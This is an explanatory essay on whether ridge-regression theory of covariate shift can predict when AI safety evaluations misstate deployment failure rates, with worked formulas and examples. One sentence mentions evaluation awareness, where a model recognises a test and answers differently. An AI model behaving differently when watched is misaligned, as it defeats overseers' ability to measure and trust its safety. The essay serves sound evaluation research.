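# Can Ridge Regression Theory Predict When Safety Evaluations Mislead About Deployment?

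## What would it mean for a safety evaluation to mislead about deployment?

An AI evaluation is a test that a developer or an outside group runs on a model to find out what it will be like in use. Capability evaluations measure what the model can do, such as repair a faulty program or find a security hole. Safety evaluations measure how often it behaves badly, for instance by helping with a violent plan or deceiving the user about its own work. Many evaluations take place before deployment (the model's release to users) because the results help the developer decide whether to release it. For a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, the test usually consists of a set of prompts (messages the model replies to) and a grader, often another language model, that marks each reply.

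The developer then has a failure rate on those prompts, but needs to know the rate on prompts that users have yet to type. Statisticians now have an exact theory for a much simpler version of this problem, in which the model is fitted by ridge regression, a method from 1970 for fitting linear relations to data. The theory gives formulas for the prediction error on inputs that differ systematically from those used in the fit. It is an open question how far a developer can use these formulas to predict when a safety evaluation will mislead about deployment.

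### Test prompts and real prompts

The task mix of a set of prompts is the share of each kind of task in it. In mid-2025, practical guidance made up 29% of ChatGPT messages and computer programming 4.2%, according to United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. The mix changes over time. In the same figures, writing had fallen from 36% to 24% of messages, while information-seeking had grown from 14% to 24%. On Claude.ai, the ten most common tasks fell from 24% of traffic in November to 19% in February, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026). New features also change the mix. After an image tool came out in April 2026, multimedia use rose to 7.8% of ChatGPT messages, according to OpenAI's *How the world is putting ChatGPT to work* (2026). So even a perfect copy of last month's traffic would be somewhat out of date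 for a model with new abilities.

Most test suites don't try to match deployment traffic. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) report that test suites usually draw on handwritten prompts, synthetic prompts, and real prompts that testers picked because they were difficult, severe or adversarial. This makes sense because some serious failures are rare in ordinary use. In real ChatGPT use, GPT-5.1 gave replies that assisted violent wrongdoing about 20 times in 100,000, so a tester who graded 1,000 ordinary replies would most likely find none and learn nothing about how the model fails.

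OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, says that the company built its main safety benchmarks around cases that earlier models handled poorly, and that the error rates are "not representative of average production traffic". OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) lists evaluations with challenging prompts and evaluations with representative prompts under separate headings.

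### Level, order and direction

A safety evaluation misleads when someone draws a false conclusion about deployment from it, so a test's difficulty alone does not make it misleading. Three kinds of error matter here. A level error is a wrong failure rate, where the model fails much more or much less often in deployment than on the test. An order error is a wrong ranking, where the model that looks safer on the test is less safe in deployment. A direction error is a mistake about whether an update made the model safer or less safe.

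Williams and colleagues at OpenAI published failure rates for the GPT-5 series from both evaluation and deployment. The evaluation rates come from "challenging prompts", which are production prompts that had already caused misbehaviour. The deployment rates come from automated graders that checked de-identified ChatGPT conversations after release.

| Error | Comparison | Failures on challenging prompts | Failures in use, per 100,000 replies |
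|---|---|---|---|
| Level | GPT-5.1, harassment | 29.4% | 70.4 |
| Order | GPT-5 against GPT-5.2, harassment | 24.1% against 19.0% | 32.0 against 56.0 |
| Direction | GPT-5 to GPT-5.1, violent wrongdoing | 1.8% to 4.1% | 35.2 to 19.7 |

The level error is a factor of more than 400, but it is the least troubling of these, since OpenAI tells readers not to take such scores as frequencies. However, the GPT-6 Astra card also prints older models' scores next to the new one's, and OpenAI offers them as a guide to relative performance. That is a claim about order and direction, which needs separate support. One reason to doubt it is how testers choose the prompts. If they collect prompts on which an older model failed, its successor will tend to look improved, even if it fails just as often as the older model on other prompts.

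GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 served users in different months, so some of the gap between 32.0 and 56.0 in the table may come from a change in what people asked. Also, a direction error matters only when the deployment rate changed appreciably. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, the failure rate for violent content fell from 14.5% to 9.1% on the test prompts, while the rate in deployment rose from 11.3 to 11.4 per 100,000. This is technically a direction error, but the deployment rate barely changed.

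When only two versions are compared, order and direction errors are the same mistake. The separate names are still useful because the errors affect different decisions. A wrong order leads a buyer or regulator to prefer the wrong model, while a wrong direction leads a developer to keep a harmful change or discard a good one. Developers have also begun to forecast deployment rates before a release and check the forecasts afterwards, which makes all of these errors measurable.

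### Regression with two task types

Suppose a model handles only coding and health advice. A feature is a number that describes an input, and here two features are enough. The first takes the value +1 or −1, equally often, on coding prompts and is zero on health prompts; the second does the same on health prompts and is zero on coding prompts. Both average zero. Linear regression assumes that the correct output is a weighted sum of the features plus random noise,

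y = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε,

and estimates the true coefficients β from examples.

The covariance matrix records how much the inputs vary along each feature direction and how much the features vary together. In this toy case, it contains only the task mix. If 80% of prompts are about coding, the first feature has variance 0.8, the second has variance 0.2, and the remaining entries are zero because no prompt is of both kinds. Real prompts need thousands of overlapping features, and the covariance matrix then only summarizes the mix, so two quite different sets of prompts can have the same matrix.

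Ordinary least squares picks the coefficients that make the average squared error on the training examples as small as possible. Ridge regression adds a charge for large coefficients. As Patil, Du and Tibshirani (2024), in *Optimal Ridge Regularization for Out-of-Distribution Prediction*, write it, the method chooses b to minimise

‖y − Xb‖²/n + λ‖b‖²,

where n is the number of examples, X holds their features, y now stands for the whole list of their outputs, and λ is the ridge penalty. The penalty steadies the fit when data are few or noisy. The price is that it pulls coefficients towards zero, and it pulls hardest along directions in which the training inputs vary little, since the data there offer the least resistance.

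For example, suppose both true coefficients equal 1, λ is 0.2, and training data is unlimited with the 80/20 mix. Each fitted coefficient then equals s/(s + λ), where s is the training variance of its feature. This gives 0.8/1.0 = 0.8 for coding and 0.2/0.4 = 0.5 for health advice. The error vector δ, the fitted coefficients minus the true ones, is (−0.2, −0.5). The model is worse at health advice because health advice makes up a smaller share of the training data.

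Excess risk is the expected squared prediction error beyond the noise that no predictor could remove. It equals δᵀΣδ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the test inputs. In the two-task example, it is the coding share times 0.04 plus the health share times 0.25, which comes to 0.082 on the training mix.

If the mix of prompts changes but the right answer to each prompt stays the same, the change is a covariate shift. *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression* (Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington, 2021) defines this as a difference between the training and test inputs with no change in how the labels depend on them. Patil and colleagues distinguish it from regression shift, in which the relation between input and correct output changes. Covariate shift alone also does not cover evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise when it is being tested, which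 can lead it to answer the same request differently.

### Three distributions

Regression theory of this kind has two distributions, one for training and one for testing, but the question about evaluations involves three. The model learns from a training distribution with covariance matrix Σ_T, the tester examines it on an evaluation distribution with Σ_E, and users encounter it on a deployment distribution with Σ_D. Training produces the error vector δ. The other two covariance matrices weight this same vector, giving an error of δᵀΣ_E δ in evaluation and δᵀΣ_D δ in deployment.

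Suppose a developer tests the model above on an even mix of coding and health prompts, then releases it to users who ask about health 80% of the time. Its excess risk is 0.145 on the evaluation and 0.208 in deployment, so the evaluation is about 30% too low. A second model, trained on an even mix with a heavier penalty of one third, misses both coefficients by 0.4, and its excess risk is 0.160 whatever the mix. The first model therefore looks better on the evaluation but is worse in deployment. If the second model is an update of the first, the developer sees a worse score even though users get a better product. The change of mix alone causes all three errors, since neither model behaves differently under test.

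The third distribution also limits what we can borrow from existing theorems. Much of the theory compares a shifted test distribution with the training distribution. If both the test prompts and the real prompts are shifted, knowing that a shift raises the error above its training-mix value is of little help to an evaluator, who needs to know which of the two shifted errors is larger. Tripuraneni and colleagues do compare test distributions with each other. In one of their examples, the feature directions fall into two groups, with high and low training variance, and the error grows as the test distribution moves weight from the high-variance group to the low-variance group, much as it does here with health advice. But their general ranking of shifts is only a partial order, so it leaves many pairs of distributions unranked.

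### Two ways to map the theory onto evaluation

There are two ways to carry this over to language models, both examined below. Neither yet lets us use a formula to prove anything about a language model.

In the first mapping, the AI model is the fitted estimator and prompts are the inputs. Training has produced some error vector, and the tester measures the same fixed model twice, on Σ_E and on Σ_D, as in the two-task example. This mapping is appealing because it ties the gap between test and use to how the two sets of prompts differ, which an evaluator could in principle measure. It also requires strong assumptions. A language model produces text rather than a number, and it is trained in several stages on different data rather than by a single ridge fit. A grader judges safety failures yes or no, whereas the theory uses a squared distance. Patil and colleagues also build their inputs from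 independent random entries, and a mix of distinct task types may not have that structure.

In the second mapping, the evaluator fits a regression. Each data point is an AI model, with its evaluation score as the input and its failure rate in deployment as the output, and the aim is to predict that rate for a model that has not been released yet. The language model can be arbitrarily complicated, as long as the relation between scores and failure rates is simple. "Training distribution" now refers to the past models to which the evaluator fitted the line. Covariate shift means that the new model's scores lie outside the range of the old ones. Regression shift means that a given score no longer corresponds to the same failure rate in deployment, perhaps because users have changed or the developer has trained against the test.

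Williams and colleagues used a regression of this kind as a baseline for their own forecasting method. For each category of disallowed content, they fitted a straight line relating the logarithm of the failure rate in use to the logarithm of the failure rate on challenging prompts, then forecast GPT-5.4's failure rate in use from that line. They applied no ridge penalty and fitted each line to only three models (GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2), which is very little data for estimating two coefficients. For extremism, all three models had zero failures on the test prompts, which left almost no information for estimating a slope. For violent wrongdoing, the published figures give a slope of about −0.6, so the line predicts lower failure rates in use for models that fail more often on the test.

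Hardly anyone would believe that slope, and a ridge penalty is the standard remedy for such a fit. Penalizing only the slope would flatten the line and pull the forecast towards the average rate of past models. The theory can address how strong the penalty should be, but its exact results are for large samples of independent examples, and successive releases from one company are few and not independent.

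## What does the exact theory say about ridge regression on a shifted distribution?

The two-task example had unlimited training data, so the penalty and the task mix determined the error vector δ. Real training data are limited and noisy, so δ also depends on which examples are in the training set, and its size on new inputs is partly random. With many features and many examples, this randomness averages out, and the excess risk of a ridge fit approaches a value given by a fairly short formula, even when the test inputs have a different distribution from the training inputs.

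### The formula

The most general statement for a single ridge fit is a proposition by Patil and colleagues. With p features and n training examples, φ = p/n is the number of features per example. Σ_0 is the covariance matrix of whatever inputs the model is tested on, so Σ_E takes its place for an evaluation and Σ_D for deployment. I is the identity matrix, σ² is the variance of the noise, and tr̄[A] means the average of the diagonal entries of a matrix A. Two auxiliary numbers come first:

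μ = λ + φ tr̄[μΣ_T(Σ_T + μI)⁻¹]

ṽ = φ tr̄[Σ_0Σ_T(Σ_T + μI)⁻²] / (1 − φ tr̄[Σ_T²(Σ_T + μI)⁻²])

The excess risk under covariate shift is then the sum of

bias = μ² βᵀ(Σ_T + μI)⁻¹(ṽΣ_T + Σ_0)(Σ_T + μI)⁻¹β

variance = σ²ṽ

(The full proposition has further terms for regression shift.)

The theory is easier to understand one principal direction of the training data at a time. These directions are perpendicular in feature space, and the training inputs' components along them are uncorrelated. The training inputs have variance s_i along the i-th direction, and the test inputs have variance r_i, called the overlap coefficient, along the same direction. In the two-task example, the directions were coding and health advice, s_i was a task's share of the training prompts, and r_i was its share of the test prompts.

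μ is the effective penalty. It appears on both sides of its equation, so one usually finds it by starting from a guess and substituting repeatedly. Rearranging the equation gives μ = λ/(1 − d/n), where d is the sum of s_i/(s_i + μ) over all directions. A direction adds nearly 1 to d if its training variance s_i is far above μ and nearly 0 if it is far below, so d is roughly the number of directions the fit uses. The closer d comes to the number of examples n, the more the effective penalty exceeds the nominal penalty λ. If every s_i is 1 and λ is 0.2, then μ is 0.2 with unlimited data, 0.32 with two examples per feature, and 1.35 with two features per example.

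Averaged over possible training sets, the fitted coefficient in direction i is s_i/(s_i + μ) times the true one. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) gives a more general form of this result. This is the shrinkage from the two-task example, with μ in place of λ. It can occur even without a penalty. If there are more features than examples, many coefficient vectors fit the data perfectly, and the ridge fit approaches the shortest of them as λ approaches zero. In that limit μ stays above zero, so the coefficients are still shrunk on average.

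The factor ṽ measures how strongly random disturbances in the training data affect test predictions. Its numerator is the sum of r_i s_i/(s_i + μ)², divided by n. For a given test variance, a direction contributes most when s_i is close to μ. When s_i is much larger, the data determine the coefficient precisely, and when it is much smaller, the penalty keeps the coefficient near zero, so disturbances barely change it. The denominator depends only on the training data. With no penalty, it approaches zero as the number of features approaches the number of examples, which is why the error of an unpenalised fit rises sharply near that point.

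The bias has two parts. The part with Σ_0 is the error from average shrinkage, weighted by how much the test inputs vary in each direction. The part with ṽΣ_T comes from the random draw of training inputs: whatever signal the fit misses acts like additional noise, so ṽ multiplies it too. Atanasov, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026), in *Risk and cross validation in ridge regression with correlated samples*, count this part as variance, but the total is the same. In words,

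excess risk = shrinkage error on test inputs + ṽ × (shrinkage error on training inputs + σ²).

Only the first term and ṽ depend on the test distribution. The training run determines μ, so μ is the same for evaluation and deployment.

### Two known covariances, three different answers

Let the training inputs have variance 1 in every direction, so Σ_T = I. There are twice as many features as examples (φ = 2) and no penalty (λ = 0). The true coefficient vector β has length 1, and the noise variance is 0.1. The equation for μ becomes μ = 2μ/(1 + μ), and the solution that applies when features outnumber examples is μ = 1. On average, the fit recovers half of each true coefficient.

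If the test inputs also have an average variance of 1, ṽ is (2 × ¼)/(1 − 2 × ¼) = 1. The variance term is 0.1 and the bias is ¼(1 + βᵀΣ_0β), where βᵀΣ_0β is the variance of the test inputs in the direction of the true signal β. With no shift, this variance is 1, so the bias is 0.5 and the excess risk is 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.6.

In the shifted test distribution, two sevenths of the directions have variance 3 and the other five sevenths have variance 0.2, so the average variance is still 1. The result depends on where β lies.

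| Case | Test variance along β | Shrinkage error on test inputs | Error from the draw of training inputs | Error from noise | Excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Shift, β among high-variance directions | 3 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Shift, β among low-variance directions | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

The last two rows have the same training and test covariances, but the shift nearly doubles the error in one and reduces it by a third in the other. Someone who knew both matrices and the length of β exactly could say only that the excess risk lies between 0.4 and 1.1. If β were spread evenly over all directions, the test variance along it would be 1 and the shift would not change the error.

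The reason is geometric. With half as many examples as features, the training inputs span a random half of feature space, and the fit captures only the part of β inside that half. The missing part has squared length 0.5. Half of that lies along β, because the fit recovers β/2 on average. The other half is scattered evenly over the remaining directions, and noise adds another 0.1 that is scattered the same way. The scattered error depends only on the average test variance, while the error along β depends on the test variance in that direction.

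So comparing test prompts with real prompts, however carefully, leaves out something that matters: which features the right answers depend on.

### The check against ordinary least squares

The position of β stops mattering in one important case. If there are more examples than features and no penalty, μ is zero, the bias vanishes, and the formula reduces to

excess risk = σ² × φ/(1 − φ) × (average of r_i/s_i).

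Tripuraneni and colleagues derive the same expression directly for ordinary least squares. For normally distributed inputs, they also give a version that holds for any finite n > p + 1, with p/(n − p − 1) in place of φ/(1 − φ). With 200 examples and 100 features, the finite-size factor is 100/99 and the limiting factor is 1, so the large-sample limit is off by about 1%.

Each unit of test variance in direction i adds excess risk in proportion to 1/s_i, so it adds ten times as much where the training variance is 0.1 as where it is 1. The true coefficients don't appear in the formula because unpenalised least squares gets them right on average, so only noise causes errors. If the model in the table had four times as much training data (φ = ½), its excess risk would be 0.1 in all three rows.

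The two covariance matrices are not enough in general, because the excess risk also depends on the direction of β. Tripuraneni and colleagues can rank shifts by covariances alone, even for models more complicated than least squares, because they draw β at random with no preferred direction, which averages out the effect of its direction. Under their assumption, the excess risk in the table would be 0.6 for every test distribution with an average variance of 1. The assumption simplifies the mathematics, but I don't expect it to hold for real tasks, where some features matter much more than others.

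### What "exact" means and what it requires

The excess risk of a fitted model is random because it depends on the training set. "Exact" means that this risk converges to the formula's value as n and p grow together, with p/n approaching φ. At finite sizes, the two still differ somewhat. Tripuraneni and colleagues found good agreement with their predictions in simulations with 512 input features, and Canatar and colleagues report that their formula predicted average errors well with only a few training examples. *Minimax-optimal Scaling Laws in Ridge Regression via Transfer Learning* (Shabanzadeh, Wu and Mondelli, 2026) proves a finite-sample bound on the difference for a related two-stage procedure. The difference shrinks roughly like 1/√n, more slowly when the penalty is small, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, so it can't be used to calculate a numerical limit for a particular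 n.

Patil and colleagues need the following assumptions for the covariate-shift formula:

- The training examples are independent draws from a single distribution.
- Each input is a fixed linear mixture of p independent random entries with mean 0 and variance 1. The entries can't have very heavy tails (moments slightly above the fourth must stay bounded). The test inputs have the same structure with a different mixture.
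- The variances along the principal directions stay between two fixed positive limits as p grows.
- The outputs have mean zero and also lack very heavy tails.
- β and σ² are the same in training and testing.

The limit on small variances excludes a case that matters in practice, where the training inputs don't vary at all in some direction that the right answer depends on. Canatar and colleagues work out this case for linear regression. The fit never learns the coefficient along that direction, and adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove the resulting error.

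The true relation does not have to be linear, because Patil and colleagues define β as the best linear approximation to it and treat the remainder as noise. But if the relation is curved, the best linear approximation usually changes when the input distribution changes, even though the right answer to each input stays the same. An ordinary covariate shift can then introduce the extra terms for regression shift.

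The assumption of independent entries is the most worrying one for task mixes. Suppose there are 600 features, of which 300 are active only on coding prompts and 300 only on health prompts. The training set has 800 coding examples and 200 health examples, and there is no penalty. With 0.6 features per example overall, the formula gives μ = 0 and no bias. But the fit is really two separate regressions, and the health regression has 200 examples for 300 features. If the health inputs vary equally in all 300 directions, that regression misses a third of the squared length of the health coefficients on average. Applying the formula to each task separately corrects the prediction in this case. When tasks share some features and not others, neither calculation is correct without changes.

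Even where the assumptions hold, using the formula requires knowing Σ_T, Σ_0, β and σ². Atanasov and colleagues call such formulas "omniscient". When there is no shift, generalised cross-validation avoids the need for these quantities. It multiplies the mean squared training error by (μ/λ)², a factor that the evaluator can estimate from the training data, and the result approaches the true test error. Atanasov and colleagues show that this depends on the training and test covariances being equal. Under covariate shift, training and test error are not generally proportional, so no such correction factor exists. An evaluator then needs other information about β or about errors on the shifted inputs.

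### Exact values and worst-case bounds

An older approach bounds the test error using a distance between the two distributions. Shabanzadeh and colleagues list three terms in the best-known version, by Ben-David and colleagues (2010): the error on the source distribution, the discrepancy between the distributions, and the joint error of the best single classifier for both. The bound does not assume independent entries, and it holds for every classifier in a given class.

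This generality makes the guarantees less precise, as the table above shows. The two shifted rows have the same training inputs and the same test inputs, so any distance between the training and test input distributions is the same for both. A guarantee based on that distance must cover the case with excess risk 1.1, so it is far too pessimistic for the case with 0.4. Distances are also never negative, so adding one to the training-distribution error can't show that a shift makes the test easier.

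Another problem is that these are only upper bounds. *Analysis of Information Transfer from Heterogeneous Sources via Precise High-dimensional Asymptotics* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) studies whether adding data from a second task helps or hurts. Upper bounds could not settle this, because showing that one option is worse requires a lower bound on its error. Likewise, if we know only that the evaluation error is at most 0.9 and the deployment error is at most 1.5, either could be larger.

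Minimax theory gives lower bounds on the error of the best possible method on the hardest problem in a class. In *Optimal Algorithms in Linear Regression under Covariate Shift*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) assume that both covariance matrices are known and let β be anywhere in an ellipsoid. They find that an optimal method is to take the best estimator for the training distribution and apply a linear transformation computed from the two matrices. *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift* (2026) drops the linear model and finds that the rate at which error falls depends on the pair of distributions only through a "transfer function". These results are useful for choosing a training method, but an evaluator needs to know the error of a model that is already trained, with one particular δ.

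Tripuraneni and colleagues argue for giving up some generality to get precise predictions. That seems right for predicting whether an evaluation will mislead, since we need to know the size and sign of the gap. But when the data have an awkward structure, the exact formula can be wrong, as it was for the 200 health examples, while a loose bound still holds.

### Who derived which version

The first results assumed no distribution shift. According to the history in Ramchandran and Mukherjee (2026), *Pooling Versus Ensembling for Ridge Regression Under Covariate Shift*, Dobriban and Wager published early formulas for the limiting error of ridge regression in 2018, and Hastie and colleagues later covered arbitrary covariances and fits without a penalty. Several groups extended the theory to shifted test distributions around 2021.

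Canatar and colleagues did so for kernel regression, which is ridge regression on a large, possibly infinite set of features defined by a similarity function. They used the replica method, a technique from the physics of disordered materials that is not fully rigorous, but their formula for the linear case rearranges term by term into the bias and variance above. They also tested the kernel formula on 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They varied how often each image appeared in the test, searching for test distributions with a lower or higher predicted error than the training distribution. They found both kinds, and the errors of actual kernel fits and of a trained neural network closely matched the predictions, so a shift can make a test easier for real models as well as in the formula.

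Tripuraneni and colleagues used random matrix theory to study random-feature regression, which passes the inputs through one layer of a neural network with random, untrained weights and fits a ridge regression to the outputs. Their general formula is long, but when the number of random features is very large and the training and test inputs have the same overall scale, it reduces to the formula for linear ridge regression with a larger penalty, because the network's nonlinearity acts as extra regularisation. In this limit the model can learn only linear functions of its inputs, so the result is a smaller step towards real neural networks than it may seem. They believed that even the linear ridge formula under covariate shift was new, though Canatar and colleagues had derived it in the same year with a less rigorous method.

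Yang and colleagues studied training with least squares on pooled data from a source task and a target task. In one of their examples, a source with shifted inputs gives a lower error on the target than an unshifted source whenever the source has fewer examples than the target, and always gives a higher error when it has more. Whether a shift hurts can therefore depend on the amount of data as well as the direction of the shift.

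*High-Dimensional Kernel Methods under Covariate Shift* (2024) notes that researchers had already analysed kernel regression under covariate shift extensively for a fixed number of dimensions. Newer work let the dimension grow. Patil and colleagues' 2024 theory is more general than earlier versions, which assumed normally distributed features, a truly linear relation or a positive penalty. It needs none of these assumptions and allows somewhat negative penalties, which matters for choosing the penalty.

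The extensions from 2026 relax the assumption of one training run on independent examples. Atanasov and colleagues allow the examples to be correlated, as in a time series, and recover the earlier formula when the correlation is zero. They also prove that when the noise is correlated in the same way as the inputs, a test example correlated with the training examples has a lower expected error than an independent one. A language-model benchmark that closely resembles the training data may similarly understate the error on independent examples.

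Ramchandran and Mukherjee study training data drawn from several clusters with different average inputs, and compare one pooled fit with an average of separate fits. If β is random with no preferred direction, the pooled fit always does better when both approaches use their best penalties. For a fixed β, which approach does better depends on where the cluster averages lie relative to β, which they note is hard to estimate when there are about as many features as examples. This is the same difficulty as in the table, but here it arises within the training set.

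Shabanzadeh and colleagues study the setup closest to how developers build language models. They fit a ridge regression on a source dataset, then fit a second one on a target dataset with a penalty on the distance from the first set of coefficients, much as fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model. Their formula has an effective penalty for each stage and allows the two stages to differ in both their inputs and their true coefficients. However, it gives the error only on the distribution used to train the second stage, so it does not cover a fine-tuned model deployed on a third distribution.

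## When does an evaluation understate or overstate deployment error in a linear model?

Once training is over, a third distribution causes no extra difficulty for a linear model. The error vector δ is then fixed, and only the covariance matrix that weights it differs between evaluation and deployment. Subtracting one excess risk from the other gives the gap identity:

deployment excess risk − evaluation excess risk = δᵀ(Σ_D − Σ_E)δ.

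If the gap is positive, the evaluation understates deployment error. If it is negative, the evaluation overstates it.

The identity holds however the model's coefficients were fitted. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) writes excess risk in this quadratic form for two fitting methods. *Transfer Learning for Benign Overfitting in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (Kim, Kim and Park, 2025) does the same for a method that fits one dataset and then changes the coefficients as little as possible to fit a second one exactly. The identity does require the correct output to be linear in the features, with the same β in evaluation and deployment. It also leaves out noise, so if outputs are noisier in deployment, the raw squared error rises by the difference in noise variance as well.

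### Mismatch matters only where the model is wrong

To predict the gap before training, a developer needs its average over possible training sets. For any matrix A, δᵀAδ equals tr(δδᵀA), where tr is the sum of the diagonal entries. The average gap is therefore

tr(M(Σ_D − Σ_E)),

where M is the mean of δδᵀ. The diagonal of M holds the mean squared error of each coefficient, and the other entries record how errors in different coefficients go together. Σ_T does not appear. The amount of training data, its task mix and its noise all affect the gap, but only by changing M.

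A large mismatch between Σ_E and Σ_D is therefore harmless if it is confined to directions in which the model makes no error. For example, if a feature's coefficient is exactly right, inputs can vary a hundred times as much along that feature in deployment as in evaluation without adding to the error.

An evaluation can also understate deployment error when the correlation between features changes. Suppose two features each have variance 1 in both evaluation and deployment, and the model's coefficients are off by 0.5 and −0.5. If the features have correlation 0.8 in the evaluation, the two errors mostly cancel and the excess risk is 0.1. If the correlation in deployment is −0.8, the errors reinforce each other and the excess risk is 0.9. An evaluator who compared the features one at a time would see no difference between the two sets of inputs.

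Sometimes the covariances alone determine the sign of the gap. If deployment inputs vary at least as much as evaluation inputs in every direction, no linear model can have a lower excess risk in deployment than in evaluation. Adding independent random noise to the evaluation inputs has this effect. Scaling up all the inputs does too, because, as Canatar and colleagues point out, any mismatch between two linear functions grows with distance from the origin.

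If the evaluation and deployment distributions have the same total variance but different covariance matrices, deployment inputs vary more than evaluation inputs in at least one direction and less in at least one other. The evaluation understates the error of a model that is wrong only along a direction where deployment inputs vary more, and overstates it for a model that is wrong only along a direction where they vary less. Whether the evaluation understates or overstates error therefore depends on the model as well as the inputs.

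### A least-squares example

As an example, consider a linear model with 100 features, trained without a ridge penalty on 301 examples with normally distributed inputs and noise variance 1. Half of the directions are strong, with training variance 4, and half are weak, with training variance 0.25. Because n − p − 1 is 200, the finite-sample result of Tripuraneni and colleagues corresponds to M = Σ_T⁻¹/200. The mean squared coefficient error is therefore 1/800 in each strong direction and 16 times as large, 1/50, in each weak one.

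| Test inputs | Variance in strong directions | Variance in weak directions | Expected excess risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as training | 4 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| Moderately shifted | 1 | 3.25 | 3.31 |
| Concentrated on weak directions | 0.25 | 4 | 4.02 |

All three rows have the same total variance. If the evaluation matches the training data and deployment matches the middle row, the evaluation error is 0.50 and the deployment error is 3.31, more than six times as high. If the tester instead builds a suite concentrated on the weak directions, and deployment matches training, the evaluation error is 4.02 and the deployment error is 0.50. This second case is a linear counterpart of a test suite made of hard cases.

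More training data shrinks the gap between evaluation and deployment error but does not change their ratio. With 1,101 examples, all three errors fall to a fifth of their values in the table, so the deployment error in the middle row would still be 6.6 times the error on a matched evaluation. The errors in the table are averages over training sets. With normally distributed noise, the deployment error of 3.31 has a standard deviation of about 0.7 across training runs, so the gap for a particular model can be well above or below the average.

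Least squares always makes its largest coefficient errors in the directions with the least training variance. Ridge regression need not. In the large-sample theory, if β_i is the component of β along the i-th direction, the mean squared error of the fitted coefficient there is

μ²β_i²/(s_i + μ)² + κs_i/(s_i + μ)².

The constant κ depends on the training set-up and is the same for every direction. The first term comes from shrinkage and the second from random disturbances. When s_i is far below μ, the total is close to β_i², which is large only if the right answer depends on that direction. So a kind of input that was rare in training may be dangerous or harmless, and an evaluator can't tell which from its rarity alone.

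### Easier and harder shifts

Tripuraneni and colleagues give a condition under which one test distribution, A, is easier than another, B. It uses the ratio of A's variance to B's in each principal direction of the training data. A is easier than B if this ratio never falls as the training variance of the directions increases, and if A's average variance is no greater than B's.

The rows of the table above are in order of how easily they satisfy this condition, easiest first. For least squares, each unit of test variance in direction i adds error proportional to 1/s_i, so moving test variance towards better-trained directions must lower the total error.

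The condition applies directly to an evaluation and a deployment distribution, even if both differ from training. An evaluation understates the expected error of a least-squares fit if it is easier than deployment, and overstates that error if it is harder.

Tripuraneni and colleagues need more assumptions for random-feature regression. As in their other results, they assume that β has no preferred direction. If the training inputs and both sets of test inputs also have the same overall scale, a harder shift never lowers the bias. It also never lowers the total error if the noise variance is at most ω, a constant that measures how nonlinear the network's activation function is. For the ReLU activation at unit scale, ω is about 0.36.

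Without the limit on noise, an easier shift can increase the error. In a set-up with four times as many input features as training examples, they found that the error fell as the shift became easier when the noise variance was 0.25, but rose when it was 4. The ridge formula above suggests that this happens because, with so few examples, μ can exceed most of the training variances, and the error from noise grows with s_i when s_i is below μ. An easier test then puts more weight on the directions where noise affects the fit most.

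Choosing the penalty well removes this problem. When the penalty minimises the error and β has no preferred direction, the two terms of the ridge formula add up to b²μ/(s_i + μ), where b² is the mean squared true coefficient. This sum falls as s_i rises, so a harder shift can't lower the error, however noisy the data. Tripuraneni and colleagues prove a matching result for a very large number of random features. They also find that the best penalty in this setting is the same for every test distribution of the same scale, so a developer who tuned it on training-like data would not need to retune it for deployment.

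When the scales differ, the order can also fail because a nonlinear activation may respond more or less strongly to the larger test inputs than it did to the training inputs. This mismatch makes the model systematically overestimate or underestimate the true coefficients, and more features or a smaller penalty can then increase the bias.

### Pairs that have no order

With two groups of directions and equal total variance, one distribution is always easier than the other. With more groups this is often not true, because the shift helps in some directions and hurts in others. Tripuraneni and colleagues give an example with four groups of equal size and training variances of 0.60, 0.24, 0.12 and 0.04. The table below uses two of their test distributions, one as the evaluation and the other as deployment. The errors come from the formula for the best penalty, with the squared true coefficients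 adding up to 1 in each group.

| | Test variance where training has 0.60 | Where it has 0.24 | Where it has 0.12 | Where it has 0.04 | Error at μ = 0.01 | Error at μ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.24 | 0.100 | 0.888 |
| Deployment | 0.24 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.135 | 0.866 |

At μ = 0.01, which means plentiful or clean data, the model has learned every group except the weakest fairly well. Deployment puts the most weight on that group, so the evaluation understates deployment error by about a quarter. At μ = 1, the model has learned little about any of the three weaker groups. The evaluation now slightly overstates deployment error, because it puts less weight than deployment does on the one group the model has learned something about. The evaluation and deployment inputs are the same in both cases. In the original experiment, Tripuraneni and colleagues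 reversed the order of evaluation and deployment error by changing the number of random features, and again by changing the activation function.

Most pairs of real task mixes probably have no order, since the condition must hold in every direction. But exceptions in a few directions out of thousands have little effect unless the variances there are very large. For larger violations, Tripuraneni and colleagues prove upper and lower bounds on the error relative to a test that matches training, if the scales are equal and the noise is low enough. The same argument works for least squares. For the moderately shifted inputs in the earlier example, it bounds the error between 1 and 13 times the matched error, and the true multiple is 6.6. An evaluator could bound the evaluation and deployment errors separately in this way, but the bounds show which error is larger only if the two ranges don't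 overlap.

### Beneficial and malignant shifts

*Minimum-Norm Interpolation Under Covariate Shift* (Mallinar, Zane and colleagues, 2024) calls a shift beneficial if the excess risk is lower on the test distribution than on the training distribution, and malignant if it is higher. An evaluation on held-out data from the training distribution overstates deployment error under a beneficial shift and understates it under a malignant one.

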